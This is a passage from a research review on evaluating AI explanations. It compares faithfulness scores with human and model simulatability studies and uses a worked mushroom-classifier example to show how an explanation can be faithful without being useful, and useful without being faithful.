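Someone who knows nothing about the task can therefore do no better than repeat the model's answer, so the person and the model together can never outperform the model alone. The explanation can still improve the person's knowledge of g. Chen and colleagues imagine an alien who understands no human language and sorts articles by topic. If the model highlights "basketball" in sports articles, the alien can learn that the model associates the word with sport. But because the word is only a string of symbols to the alien, the highlighting doesn't help it judge whether the model is right about a particular article.

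People with intuitions about the task can compare the explanation with what they know. A judge might distrust a prediction of reoffending because it depends on race, which should be irrelevant, or because it treats education as a sign of risk when the judge has reason to think that educated people reoffend less. In both cases, the judge is using information about z that did not come from the model.

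Intuitions can also mislead. A classifier for fake hotel reviews treated the word "Chicago" as evidence of a fake. The word was informative because crowdworkers had written the fake reviews about Chicago hotels, and people inventing a stay are less likely to mention a particular street or neighbourhood. Most people would consider the word irrelevant and might overrule the classifier. An explanation could teach them why it matters, but only if it made the reason clear. Chen and colleagues suggest adding information about f and z, such as that the classifier is right 90% of the time when "Chicago" is an important feature.

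The theorem concerns people who can see the model's output for the case in question, so it does not rule out learning that is measured in an unaided test, where the output is hidden. Suppose the alien has to separate sports articles from others, with half of each, and the model is right 90% of the time. If explanations teach the alien to reproduce the model's answer 80% of the time, regardless of whether that answer is right, the alien will be correct on 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% of articles, compared with 50% by guessing. The alien needs no intuition about sport to do this, only reason to believe that the model is usually right. Chen and colleagues consider learning over time and reach the compatible conclusion that, without intuitions, a person's knowledge of the task cannot go beyond the model's.

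The learning experiments do not test this limit, because none of them used only the explanations of a model that makes mistakes to teach people who lacked relevant intuitions. Most of the explanations contained more than g. The maps of retinas and the highlighted birds depended on the correct labels, and the nutrition explanations stated true facts about food. AlphaZero's moves and calculations came from the model alone, but the learners were grandmasters, who have unusually strong intuitions about chess.

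The part of the theorem about model error also seems too strong in practice. The proof assumes that all of g is known, but a person usually sees only its output for one case. If the explanation includes the model's confidence, even the alien can use the general rule that models err more often when they are unsure. This would not improve the alien's accuracy, because with two labels it should still follow an answer that is 55% likely to be right, but it would know which articles to refer to someone else.

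Chen and colleagues also tested how intuitions affect people's use of explanations. They asked 242 people to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year from two attributes, age and education. Participants saw a prediction and the attribute that had supposedly determined it, but the researchers had made up both. For 106 participants, they renamed the attributes "feature A" and "feature B" so that everyday knowledge about income was of little use. This group agreed with 70.64% of the predictions, while those who saw the real names agreed with 54.32%. Half of the predictions contradicted the common intuition that education matters more than age and that both raise income, so someone who relied only on that intuition would have agreed with about half of the predictions.

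To isolate the effect of the explanation, the researchers looked at 70 people who held these intuitions and had seen the real names. When the prediction fitted their intuitions, they agreed with it 90.71% of the time if the explanation cited education and 83.57% if it cited age. The difference of about 7 points is significant (p = 0.017), but the prediction had a much larger effect. When the prediction went against their intuitions and the explanation cited education, they agreed only 22.14% of the time.

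The experiment shows that people follow a model more when they cannot judge its reasons, and somewhat more when its reasons match their own. It does not test the theorem directly, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, because the invented profiles had no correct answers and the experiment measured only agreement. A direct test would use real cases and a model with known errors, and would show the model's output to everyone but its explanation to only some people. If the theorem holds, the explanation should not make people more accurate when the features have meaningless names, but it might when the features have their real names.

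## Comparing faithfulness and usefulness scores for the same explanations

If explanations that scored well on faithfulness also reliably helped people, developers could skip most human trials, which are slow and expensive. A few studies have checked this by scoring the same explanation methods for both faithfulness and usefulness. Their measures of usefulness differ. Some test whether people or models can predict the explained model's output (g in the earlier notation), and others test whether people notice when that output is wrong (z).

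### Six attribution methods in three settings

Colin and colleagues measured how well people could predict a classifier's output on new images without seeing explanations for them. In each of three sessions, participants studied five images with the classifier's outputs and then predicted its output for seven new ones. They could look back at the five examples, so the test did not depend on memory. Each person saw only one kind of explanation, so that the effects of practice would not be mistaken for a benefit of the explanations.

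Colin and colleagues calculate a single Utility score as the area under the curve of Utility-K, the ratio defined earlier, across the three sessions, which is roughly the average of the three ratios. In one setting, people trained with Grad-CAM maps correctly predicted 77.6%, 85.7% and 84.1% of outputs in the three sessions, while people trained without explanations correctly predicted 55.7%, 66.2% and 62.9%. The ratios are 1.39, 1.29 and 1.34, so Utility is 1.34.

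A control group saw maps that highlighted visually striking parts of each picture without using the classifier. If these maps had helped, it would probably have been because highlighting of any kind makes people pay more attention. The study recruited 1,150 people and analysed the answers of the 723 who passed a practice task, a quiz on the instructions and some very easy test items. That left about 30 people per condition in each setting.

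The first setting used a classifier meant to tell huskies from wolves, but it relied on the background, such as snow or grass. Another used a classifier that separated leaves of two plant families that laypeople cannot distinguish by shape. The last used photos of red foxes and kit foxes, which a standard ImageNet classifier often confuses. In both animal settings, half of the outputs that participants saw were wrong, so participants who answered by identifying the animal would predict the classifier's output correctly only 50% of the time. Asterisks in the table mark scores significantly better than those from training without explanations.

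| Map shown during training | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Striking regions (control) | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Saliency | 1.06 | 1.13* | 1.00 |
| Gradient × input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11* | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20* | 1.13* | 0.93 |
| Occlusion | 1.22* | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34* | 1.10 | 0.90 |

Saliency maps show how sharply the output responds to a small change in each pixel. Gradient × input multiplies that sensitivity by the pixel's value, and SmoothGrad averages the sensitivity over noisy copies of the image.

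Only SmoothGrad helped significantly in two settings, and no method helped with the foxes. Saliency maps tied for last place on huskies and wolves but for first on leaves. Colin and colleagues suggest that the ranking changed because the relevant features differ in size. Grad-CAM's broad blobs suit a snowy background but are too coarse to pick out a vein or the edge of a leaf. Saliency maps can trace such fine details but break a large region into scattered specks.

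Colin and colleagues also conclude from the control group that a wrong explanation is worse than none. The scores of 0.95 and 0.94 support this, but the 1.02 on leaves does not, and all three are close to 1.

### Faithfulness scores against Utility

Colin and colleagues tested whether unfaithful maps caused the failure on foxes. They used the deletion score, reversed so that higher is better, and found no pattern that could explain the failure. In the other two settings, some of the methods with the best deletion scores were among the least useful, and the overall relationship looked weak or even slightly negative. Two other faithfulness scores, insertion and μFidelity, predicted Utility no better. μFidelity correlates the summed importance of random groups of pixels with the change in output when those pixels are removed.

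Colin and colleagues go further and suggest that focusing too heavily on faithfulness may reduce usefulness. They have too little data to support this. On leaves, five of the six methods had Utility scores between 1.10 and 1.13. Average accuracy was 84.8% with saliency maps and 82.6% with Grad-CAM. By the formula given earlier, detecting this difference takes more than 4,000 independent answers per condition, but each condition had about 630. The order of the five methods may therefore be largely due to chance, in which case no faithfulness score could have predicted it.

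The researchers also considered whether some maps were too complicated to understand. They roughly estimated each map's complexity by how well it compressed as a JPEG file. Simpler maps were more useful on huskies and wolves, but the result on leaves was inconclusive, and the maps of foxes were no more complex than the others.

### Showing where but not what

Colin and colleagues favour the explanation that an attribution map shows where the important pixels are but not what the classifier detects there. The location is enough for huskies and wolves, because anyone can see that the highlighted area is snow. But if a map highlights a fox's ears, a participant still does not know whether the classifier responds to their shape, their width or something else.

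To test this, the researchers cut out the regions that each method highlighted for the two classes and measured how alike they looked, using a similarity score designed to match human judgement. The scores were 0.241 to 0.309 for huskies and wolves, and 0.378 to 0.410 for foxes. On huskies and wolves, the methods whose highlighted regions looked most alike were the least useful, with a correlation of −0.97 by the published figures.

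The results for leaves fit this pattern less well. Their correlation is −0.62, which could easily arise by chance with only six methods. The leaf regions that integrated gradients highlighted had a similarity of 0.411, at least as high as for any method on foxes, but the method still significantly improved people's predictions. Colin and colleagues suggest that attribution maps may stop helping above some threshold of similarity, but this result is evidence against a single threshold for all images.

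*Sparks of Explainability* (Fel, 2024), a doctoral thesis by one of the study's lead authors, follows up on two possible remedies. One is to train models to rely on the same features as people, so that a map of where to look is easier to interpret. The other is to explain what the model detects. Fel's CRAFT method does this by automatically extracting the visual concepts a model uses and estimating the importance of each.

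### Teaching a student model

When Pruthi and colleagues compared their student models' rankings of attribution methods with rankings by sufficiency and comprehensiveness, the average agreement (Kendall's τ) was 0.39. If there are no ties, the two rankings put about 70% of pairs of methods in the same order.

The table gives the removal-based scores alongside ranks from one student, a BERT model taught in two ways. Each rank is an average over two amounts of training data. Ranks run from 1 (best) to 10 (worst) because there were ten conditions, including training with no highlights.

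| Highlights | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Student rank, attention penalty | Student rank, extra task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LIME | 0.06 | 0.32 | 7.0 | 5.0 |
| Attention | 0.11 | 0.28 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Layer conductance | 0.11 | 0.24 | 3.0 | 5.5 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.13 | 0.17 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Gradient norm | 0.25 | 0.11 | 6.5 | 6.0 |
| Gradient × input | 0.33 | 0.06 | 7.0 | 5.0 |
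| DeepLIFT | 0.39 | 0.06 | 4.0 | 9.5 |
| Random words | 0.29 | 0.04 | 8.5 | 5.5 |

Layer conductance and DeepLIFT are two more attribution methods that trace a prediction back through the network.

LIME came first on both removal-based scores, but it taught these students poorly under one of the two teaching methods. With the attention penalty, it tied for last among the seven real methods for this student and came last outright for a larger BERT student. When students learned through the extra task of predicting the highlighted words, it tied for third with both students.

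Pruthi and colleagues attribute LIME's high scores on sufficiency and comprehensiveness, both removal-based measures, to how LIME computes its weights. It uses altered texts that are much like the inputs used to compute those two scores.

For the seven real methods in the table, the rank correlation between comprehensiveness and the student's results with the attention penalty is about 0.3. Leaving out LIME raises it to about 0.7. A researcher who had not included LIME would have concluded that comprehensiveness was a good guide to what helps this student.

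LIME and attention had the two highest comprehensiveness scores but picked out mostly different words. Only 15% of the words in LIME's top tenth were also in attention's, compared with 10% for a random selection. A long film review contains plenty of evidence for its label, so deleting either set of words can weaken the prediction, even if one set is better than the other for teaching a student what to look for.

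### Helping a simulator that sees the explanation

Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein (2024), in *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework*, measured usefulness by giving a simulator model the explanation of each output it had to predict. They compared three forms of attribution, which score single words, pairs of words and pairs of phrases. In fact-checking, a pair might link a phrase in the claim to a phrase in the evidence. They applied three attribution techniques to two language models and two datasets, for 12 cases in total, and adjusted the explanations so that each form cited the same number of words.

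Pairs of phrases gave the highest simulatability in 9 of the 12 cases, raising the simulator's F1 score by up to 7.9 points. They also had the best sufficiency in 7 cases, but never the best comprehensiveness, which was highest for single words in 7 cases and for pairs of words in 5. Sun and colleagues think that phrases are more informative because they keep words in context, but that they also include words that do not affect the prediction. Whether the most faithful type of explanation was also the most useful therefore depends on which faithfulness score is used.

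The match with sufficiency may be partly because the tests are similar. In the sufficiency test, the explained model reads only the cited words, while the simulator, which has the same architecture, reads the full text with those words marked. Phrases that are enough for the explained model could plausibly help the simulator too.

Sun and colleagues argue that these explanations cannot leak the output because they add no information to the input. The label code that Pruthi and colleagues tested is a counterexample, since the position of the highlights alone can reveal the output. Sun and colleagues also cite Pruthi and colleagues as evidence that automated simulatability correlates strongly with human studies, but the human trial in that paper found no significant differences between explanations. Sun and colleagues' own results are best read as evidence about models rather than people.

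### Judging whether a label is right

*The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) tested a different kind of usefulness. Participants saw an image, the classifier's label and its confidence, and decided whether the label was correct, which requires knowledge of z. Some also saw an attribution map or the three most similar training images with that label. The classifier had labeled a third of the images correctly and a third incorrectly, and the rest had been altered to fool it. The 320 participants in the main study had no special expertise.

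| Information besides the label | Correct decisions, ImageNet | Correct decisions, dog breeds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Confidence | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Confidence and Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Confidence and extremal perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Confidence and salient-object map | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Confidence and three similar images | 76.1% | 57.2% |

Extremal perturbation searches for the small set of pixels that best preserves the model's confidence in the label. The salient-object map comes from a separate program that finds the main object in a picture, so it contains no information about the classifier. On ImageNet, this map did about as well as the two real attributions, which suggests that a map's faithfulness mattered little for this task. Similar images could help more directly. In one case, the classifier had labelled a bee-eater a lorikeet, and the photos of real lorikeets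 showed a blue and orange pattern that the bee-eater lacked. With dog breeds, similar images made people worse at the task, perhaps because the breeds looked too similar for laypeople to tell apart.

Nguyen and colleagues then tested whether three common automatic scores predicted people's accuracy on each image. All three compare the map with a box that people had drawn around the object. The pointing game checks whether the map's brightest point falls inside the box. Intersection over union is the area shared by the map and the box divided by the total area they cover. The localisation score checks whether a box drawn around the highlighted region has an intersection over union above 0.5 with the human-drawn box. The correlations with accuracy were between 0.15 and 0.22 for Grad-CAM on ImageNet, and between −0.12 and 0.07 in every other case.

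These low correlations are weak evidence about faithfulness, because the automatic scores measure agreement with people's idea of where the object is, which is closer to plausibility. If a classifier identifies wolves by the snow, a faithful map will score badly on all three. The analysis also included only images that the classifier had labelled correctly, so "accuracy" was the share of people who accepted a correct label. It did not measure whether the maps helped anyone spot a wrong one.

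### More recent comparisons

The most recent direct comparison is in *Keeping Parts Honest* (November 2026), which tests bird classifiers that base their decisions on separate parts of the image. Its faithfulness score is the correlation between each part's claimed contribution and the effect of removing that part. In a pilot study, 33 people then tried to predict each classifier's output.

| Classifier | Faithfulness (rank correlation) | Gain on the deletion curve over random order | Outputs predicted by people |
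| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IsoPartFormer (the paper's own) | 0.94 | 15.7 points | 51.5% |
| PDiscoFormer | 0.34 | 12.0 points | 33.3% |
| ProtoViT | 0.11 | 2.9 points | 46.5% |

The researchers take the result as a sign that faithful explanations make a model easier to predict. The most faithful method was the most predictable, but of the other two, the less faithful one was more predictable. The percentages are consistent with 99 answers per method, which would make IsoPartFormer's lead over ProtoViT five answers. Only its lead over PDiscoFormer was significant. People were also predicting three different classifiers, and one may be easier to predict than another regardless of the explanation.

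For written explanations, the comparison is harder because many researchers treat simulatability as a kind of faithfulness. Mayne and colleagues call explanations unfaithful when they make a predictor less accurate. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) lists simulatability as one of seven faithfulness metrics, alongside tests that insert mistakes into a chain of thought or cut it short. A study that used simulatability to score both faithfulness and usefulness would partly be correlating a measure with itself. An informative comparison needs a faithfulness test that doesn't involve a recipient of the explanation, such as the concept changes that Matton and colleagues used.

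Other recent work compares faithfulness with plausibility or preference. In *Lost in Interpretation*, Banerjee, Jha and colleagues (2026) had language models label texts in several languages, quote the words that supported each label, and write an explanation in either the language of the text or English. Asking for English changed which words the models quoted. When Qwen2.5-7B judged whether one Hindi sentence followed from another, comprehensiveness (here the share of labels that changed when the quoted words were masked) fell from 0.719 to 0.461. Overlap with the words that people had marked rose from 0.375 to 0.507 in Bengali but fell from 0.597 to 0.516 in Chinese. Label accuracy changed by at most one percentage point in these comparisons. The experiment did not test whether the English explanations helped anyone predict the model.

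In *Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations*, Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues (2024) asked 24 people to rate 20 explanation methods on criteria such as whether an explanation was easy to understand and matched how they would explain the label. They then trained a model to predict these ratings and used it to choose the best-liked explanation for each image. The chosen explanations had an average faithfulness correlation of 0.0627, compared with 0.0579 across all the methods. They conclude that choosing by preference does not sacrifice faithfulness. But both figures are close to zero, so there was little faithfulness to lose by this measure, and an explanation that people like is not necessarily useful.

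### What a weak correlation can mean

With only six methods, a measured correlation of zero is compatible with a true correlation anywhere between about −0.8 and 0.8. Adding images or participants makes each method's score more precise but does not add methods. Combining settings, as Colin and colleagues did in their plots, adds points, but they are not independent because the same six methods appear each time.

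Noise also pulls correlations towards zero. The reliability of a measure is the correlation between two independent repetitions of it. If the errors in two measures are random and unrelated, then

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the first measure × reliability of the second).

For example, with a true correlation of 0.7 and reliabilities of 0.5 and 0.4, the expected result is 0.7 × √0.2, or about 0.31.

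Nguyen and colleagues had only about two human answers for each combination of image and explanation. Suppose that people's true accuracy averages 80% and varies between images with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. The average of two answers then has a reliability of 0.4. If the automatic score is perfectly reliable, the observed correlation of 0.22 implies a true correlation of about 0.35. Noise can therefore hide part of the relationship, but it would not reduce a strong correlation to 0.22.

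The formula does not cover systematic errors, which occur when, for example, a removal-based score favours methods that resemble it or ranks methods differently depending on the replacement value. These errors can raise or lower a correlation, and collecting more data does not remove them. A weak correlation between a flawed faithfulness score and a noisy usefulness score is therefore good evidence that one score cannot replace the other, but poor evidence that faithfulness itself is unrelated to usefulness.

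The same studies even show signs that faithfulness and usefulness are related. Colin and colleagues found that all six attribution methods had higher Utility than control maps that ignored the classifier, in both settings where any maps helped. Comparing only established methods misses this difference. In Baer and colleagues' experiment, people's predictions were less accurate the further the highlighting was misplaced.

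A stronger test would vary faithfulness directly. Researchers could add noise in known increments to the maps from one method, as Zheng and colleagues did to check removal-based scores, and have a separate group of people study each version and then predict the model's outputs. The maps would keep the same general form, so differences between methods could not obscure the effect of reducing the maps' faithfulness.

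## How an explanation can be faithful without being useful, and useful without being faithful

Noise and small samples make the relationship between faithfulness and usefulness harder to measure, but an explanation can have one without the other even when every score is exact. A made-up example small enough to count by hand illustrates this.

### Four explanations of a mushroom classifier

Suppose a mushroom is poisonous if it smells foul or has green spores. Of 100 mushrooms, 40 smell foul, 10 have green spores but no foul smell, and 50 have neither. A classifier that uses only smell labels 40 mushrooms poisonous and 60 edible. It is wrong about the 10 with green spores but no foul smell, so in the earlier notation, f and g differ on 10 inputs.

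A reader who knows nothing about mushrooms can observe each one's smell and spore colour, and receives one of these explanations of the classifier:

- The smell rule: "It labels a mushroom poisonous if it smells foul."
- The full weights: the million numbers inside the neural network, whose combined effect is the smell rule.
- The textbook rule: "It labels a mushroom poisonous if it smells foul or has green spores."
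- A code word: "amber" beside each mushroom the classifier labels poisonous, and "cobalt" beside the rest.

The reader predicts the classifier's label for all 100 mushrooms and then judges which ones are actually poisonous, trusting the explanation both times. If the explanation gives them no information, they toss a coin.

| Explanation | As an account of the classifier | Labels predicted | Mushrooms judged correctly |
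| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Smell rule | True | 100 | 90 |
| Full weights | True and complete | about 50 | about 50 |
| Textbook rule | False about spores | 90 | 100 |
| Code word, in view | Says nothing about how it decides | 100 | 90 |
| Code word, taken away | Says nothing about how it decides | about 50 | about 50 |

The smell rule and the textbook rule give different answers only on the 10 mushrooms that the classifier gets wrong. A test on 20 mushrooms drawn at random has about a 10% chance of including none of these, and the two rules would then get the same score. If the test uses those 10 and 10 others, the smell rule predicts all 20 of the classifier's labels and the textbook rule predicts only 10.

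An explanation's usefulness also depends on the reader, although its faithfulness does not. A mushroom expert who assumes that the classifier is competent will predict 90 labels with no explanation, so the textbook rule adds nothing. The smell rule adds 10 and lets the expert work out exactly where the classifier errs. An engineer who can run the weights on a computer will predict all 100 labels.

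### Whether a complete explanation must help its reader

Mills and colleagues argue in ALMANACS that a fully faithful and complete explanation would, by definition, make it possible to accurately predict a model's behaviour on new inputs. Simulatability, the property of allowing such predictions, is therefore necessary for an explanation to be both faithful and complete.

The full weights omit nothing and contain nothing false, yet a reader given them does no better than chance. The argument holds only for a reader with unlimited time and skill, who could work through the million numbers for each mushroom. Mills and colleagues recognize this problem and, like Pruthi and colleagues, want a test in which only explanations that people can read will help.

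An explanation's usefulness also depends on how complete it is. "The classifier relies on smell" is true, but someone who does not know which smells count as bad signs cannot predict any labels from it. A failed prediction test therefore has at least three possible causes: the explanation is false, it leaves out too much, or the reader could not use it.

*Explanations are a Means to an End* proves a counterpart, for an ideal reader, to the earlier theorem about people without intuitions. The ideal reader knows how often each true answer occurs with each combination of input, prediction and explanation, and always makes the best choice. If this reader can already see the input and the prediction, an explanation computed from those two adds nothing. Even the prediction adds nothing if the reader can see everything the model sees.

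Any benefit from such an explanation must come from the reader's limitations. The paper describes two kinds of limited reader. One sees only a blurred version of the input, and may find an attribution easier to use than the raw data. The other has the right beliefs but does not always choose the best action. So no property of the explanation and the model alone, including faithfulness, can guarantee that a particular person will benefit.

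### Whether correct predictions make an explanation faithful

Simulatability might instead imply faithfulness. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen and colleagues call simulatability a special case of faithfulness, and Hong and Roth follow them. They reason that researchers have usually tested faithfulness by checking whether some trained model can predict the explained model's outputs from its explanations, and simulatability also requires the predictor to be human. Under this definition, every simulatable explanation is faithful, while a model's raw weights are perfectly faithful but hardly simulatable.

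Under this definition, the code word would also be perfectly faithful because it identifies every output, even though it gives no information about what produced it. Testing people on inputs other than the explained ones, as Chen and colleagues do, removes the code word's advantage, but the textbook rule still predicts 90 out of 100 labels correctly. Simulatability is a special case of faithfulness only if "faithful" means that someone can recover the outputs from the explanation, not if it means that the explanation is accurate about what produced them.

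Schneider, Meske and Vlachos (2020), in *Deceptive AI Explanations*, give these two properties separate names. Decision fidelity is how well the output can be derived from the input and the explanation. Explanation fidelity is how closely the explanation matches a trusted reference:

explanation fidelity = 1 − ‖reference − explanation‖ / ‖reference‖,

where the double bars stand for the overall size of a list of scores. Suppose that an accurate attribution gives smell a score of 1 when a mushroom smells foul, −1 when it does not, and always gives spore colour 0. An attribution that understates smell tenfold, giving 0.1 and −0.1, has an explanation fidelity of 1 − 0.9/1 = 0.1. Its decision fidelity is perfect, because the sign still reveals every label. Schneider and colleagues make the same point about any consistent distortion, which a classifier could learn to undo. Their measure of explanation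 fidelity is only as good as its reference, which in practice comes from a method such as LIME.

A natural language autoencoder, a 2026 method from Anthropic, describes a language model's internal states in English. One copy of the model writes a description of a state, a second copy tries to rebuild the state from the description, and training rewards accurate rebuilding. For three Claude models, the rebuilt states captured roughly 60% to 80% of the variation in the originals. Šekrst and Geld (2026) object in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a description can allow an accurate rebuild merely by identifying the state, without explaining it. "The state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" both identify Texas, but only the first suggests how a model might get from a question about Dallas to the answer "Austin".

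The evidence is noisy but fits their objection. Anthropic's researchers deleted individual claims from the descriptions and found that removing a true claim harmed the rebuilding more than removing a false one. But removing a false claim related to the text also did more harm than removing an unrelated one, which suggests that a false claim can raise the score if it is close to the truth. All the deleted claims were about the input text, so the experiment did not test claims about the model's reasoning.

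### Models that behave alike and work differently

A second mushroom network could sort mushrooms by spore colour and then apply the same smell test within each group. It would give every possible mushroom the same label as the original network does. The statement that the network does not use spore colour would be true only of the original.

No prediction test can distinguish the two networks. Such a test scores predictions of a network's outputs, and both networks give the same output on every input tested, so any set of predictions gets the same score on both. Removal-based scores have the same limitation.

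Models that agree on every input tested so far may still differ on others. In *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, Oh and Jin (2026) imagine one model that reads signs of disease in chest X-rays and another that reads how the patient is positioned. If positioning goes with disease in every hospital available for testing, the models make identical predictions, and testing more patients of the same kind will never distinguish them. A sick patient positioned like a healthy one would, but since no such patient turns up, somebody has to create the case, for example by adding signs of disease to an image without changing the position. This is easy with mushrooms, because even if every green-spored specimen ever collected also smelled foul, an evaluator could still describe an odourless green-spored one to the classifier and see what label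 it gave.

When two models agree on every input, an evaluator has to intervene inside them to tell them apart. In the second mushroom network, for example, disabling the smell test for the green-spored group would change labels only in that group, while the original network has no such separate part. Šekrst and Geld's standard for such interventions is a 2025 experiment in which Claude Haiku 3.5 had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. The researchers suppressed an internal pattern they had linked to Texas and substituted one linked to California, and the model answered "Sacramento". They had found the Texas pattern in a more readable network trained to imitate Haiku, so the result depends somewhat on the imitation, but the changed answer came from Haiku itself. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) applies similar interventions to models' explanations of themselves, on the grounds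 that most existing tests examine only text and behaviour.

It makes no difference to a forager which network produced the labels, but it matters to a developer who wants to correct the smell test, because in the second network they would have to correct it in two places.

### From predicting the model to knowing the task

Simulatability and task knowledge limit each other. With two labels, suppose that a reader predicts the model with accuracy s and the model is right with accuracy m. If the reader gives the same answers when asked for the truth, their accuracy on the task must lie between

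|s + m − 1| and 1 − |s − m|.

For the smell rule, s is 1 and m is 0.9, so both limits are 0.9. For the textbook rule, s and m are both 0.9, so the limits are 0.8 and 1. The textbook rule reaches the upper limit because the 10 mushrooms on which it fails to predict the classifier's answer are the same 10 that the classifier gets wrong. Someone who failed to predict the classifier's answer on 10 other mushrooms would have the same simulatability score but judge only 80 mushrooms correctly.

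The limits converge as the model improves. If m is 1, predicting the model and giving the right answer are the same thing. Oh and Jin argue that even then, a faithful explanation does not justify claims about why the answers are right. They compare two models that match the world on every input, only one of which works the way the world does. Both are perfectly accurate and can have perfectly faithful explanations, so a scientist cannot use either measure to tell which model they have, and one who has the right model holds a true belief only by luck.

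The textbook rule sorts all 100 mushrooms correctly, but the smell it relies on doesn't cause the poisoning. If someone airs a foul-smelling mushroom without green spores until the smell fades, the rule will classify it as edible even though it is still poisonous. Finding this out takes chemistry or an experiment on mushrooms. Oh and Jin accept that faithful explanations of accurate models can suggest hypotheses, provided that outside evidence supports them. They also consider building the correct causal structure into the model. An explanation could then describe that structure accurately, but the designers would already have supplied the knowledge.

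### What faithfulness should mean

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that faithfulness tests should not rely on people's judgements of explanations, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge whether an explanation is faithful would not need the explanation. They also exclude correct labels, since an evaluator must be able to assess explanations of wrong outputs. They do not accept better decisions by users as evidence either, and they give a hypothetical counterexample in which a system highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model decided. The system does need some information about when the model errs, but its explanations are still false, so the example shows that an explanation can be useful without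 being faithful.

This argument is stronger against ratings than against prediction tests, which compare people's answers with what the model actually did. Jacovi and Goldberg list forward simulation among the existing ways of checking whether an explanation leads to the model's decisions. An explanation simpler than the model must be wrong somewhere, so they would rather ask for which tasks and inputs it is faithful enough to be useful than whether it is faithful or not. How faithful an explanation needs to be then partly depends on the reader's purpose, though that purpose doesn't change how faithful it actually is.

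Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) developed their position further within a few months. In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, they call the requirement of faithfulness "vague and incomplete" because an accurate highlight can still lead people to infer reasons the model did not have. The two people who drew different rules from the same highlighted word, "sequel", had this problem. Jacovi and Goldberg propose that an explanation should be accurate about the causes of a decision and also match what people will take it to mean.

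Herman (2017), in *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability*, distinguishes descriptive explanations, which are as faithful as their form allows, from persuasive ones, which give up some faithfulness to suit their audience. People understand and trust a model more readily when it matches their expectations, so beyond some point an explanation may score well in human tests because it resembles a user's mistaken beliefs. Herman adds that this bias could grow over time, because researchers publish and imitate the methods that score best. In an experiment with 200 participants, Schneider and colleagues found that deliberately altered explanations could mislead people. Prediction tests can help guard against this if they include enough of the model's errors. For example, a reader persuaded by the textbook rule mispredicts the classifier's output for all 10 mushrooms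 that the classifier gets wrong.

Herman's remedy has two steps. A developer first produces the most faithful explanation possible in a given form, such as a decision tree 40 levels deep, and then adapts it for people, perhaps by cutting it to 10 levels. Automatic scores are enough for the first step, and comparing the two trees shows how much the second step reduced faithfulness.

Mayne and colleagues hold that a faithful explanation should, above all, help an observer predict the model's outputs on related inputs. Anyone can check such predictions, even though nobody can observe the model's true reasons directly. People also mostly use explanations to learn how a model will behave in similar cases, and LIME already uses the same idea when it imitates a model's outputs around a single input.

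But the principle that faithful explanations help prediction does not imply that every helpful explanation is faithful. The textbook rule raises the novice's accuracy from 50% to 90%, a Normalized Simulatability Gain of 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.80, even though it is false about the spores. Mayne and colleagues concede that better prediction alone does not confirm that an explanation contains the model's true criteria, so they swapped in explanations from other models and found that the models' own explanations helped slightly more. The same control would reveal the problem with the textbook rule, because any book on mushrooms would supply an equally helpful explanation.

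*Explanations are a Means to an End* cites earlier work arguing that faithfulness is neither necessary nor sufficient for improving people's understanding. The paper asks evaluators to specify the reader's decision, the possible states of the world and the value of each outcome before they choose an explanation. Doing so can change which explanation looks best. For example, all 10 mistakes made with the smell rule are poisonous mushrooms judged edible, while someone who throws every mushroom away makes 50 mistakes but never falls ill. A warning that the classifier misses one poisonous mushroom in five doesn't describe how the classifier works, but it may be enough to make an expert check the spores.

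Faithfulness still matters when explanations are judged by how well they help people with a task, because an auditor's task may be to find out a fact about the model. But judging explanations this way requires a true answer to score people's decisions against, and evaluators often don't have one for claims about a model's reasoning.

These researchers could all accept the scores in the mushroom table. They differ mainly over which score to call "faithfulness", and there is good reason to reserve the term for accuracy about the model. If faithfulness means predictive value, the textbook rule counts as mostly faithful, and the average hides its false claim about spores. If explanations are judged only by how well they serve the reader's task, the best explanation of this classifier is one that misdescribes it.

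### What to check when scores disagree

An evaluator needs a baseline to call a score high or low, and each score has a different one. For faithfulness, the baseline is random explanations. For predicting the model, it is how well people predict without an explanation, and for the task, it is how well they do when they see only the model's output. The smell rule scores low on the task by this standard, because a novice who copied the classifier's labels would also judge 90 mushrooms correctly.

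| Faithfulness | Predicting the model | Task | Possible cause | Check next |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High | High | High | The explanation is accurate and informative | Rare inputs, and internal interventions if the claim is about mechanism |
| High | High | Low | Readers learn the model's errors too (smell rule) | Decisions on the inputs the model gets wrong |
| High | Low | High | Readers answered the question themselves | Whether they knew they had to predict the model |
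| High | Low | Low | Too hard to use (full weights), or incomplete | Whether the same readers benefit from an explanation known to be good |
| Low | High | High | True of the task but not of the model (textbook rule) | Predictions on the model's errors |
| Low | High | Low | The explanation reveals the output (code word) | Predictions on other inputs, with the explanation removed |
| Low | Low | High | It teaches the task only | Whether anyone will mistake it for an account of the model |
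| Low | Low | Low | A poor explanation, or insensitive tests | Whether the tests detect an explanation known to be good |

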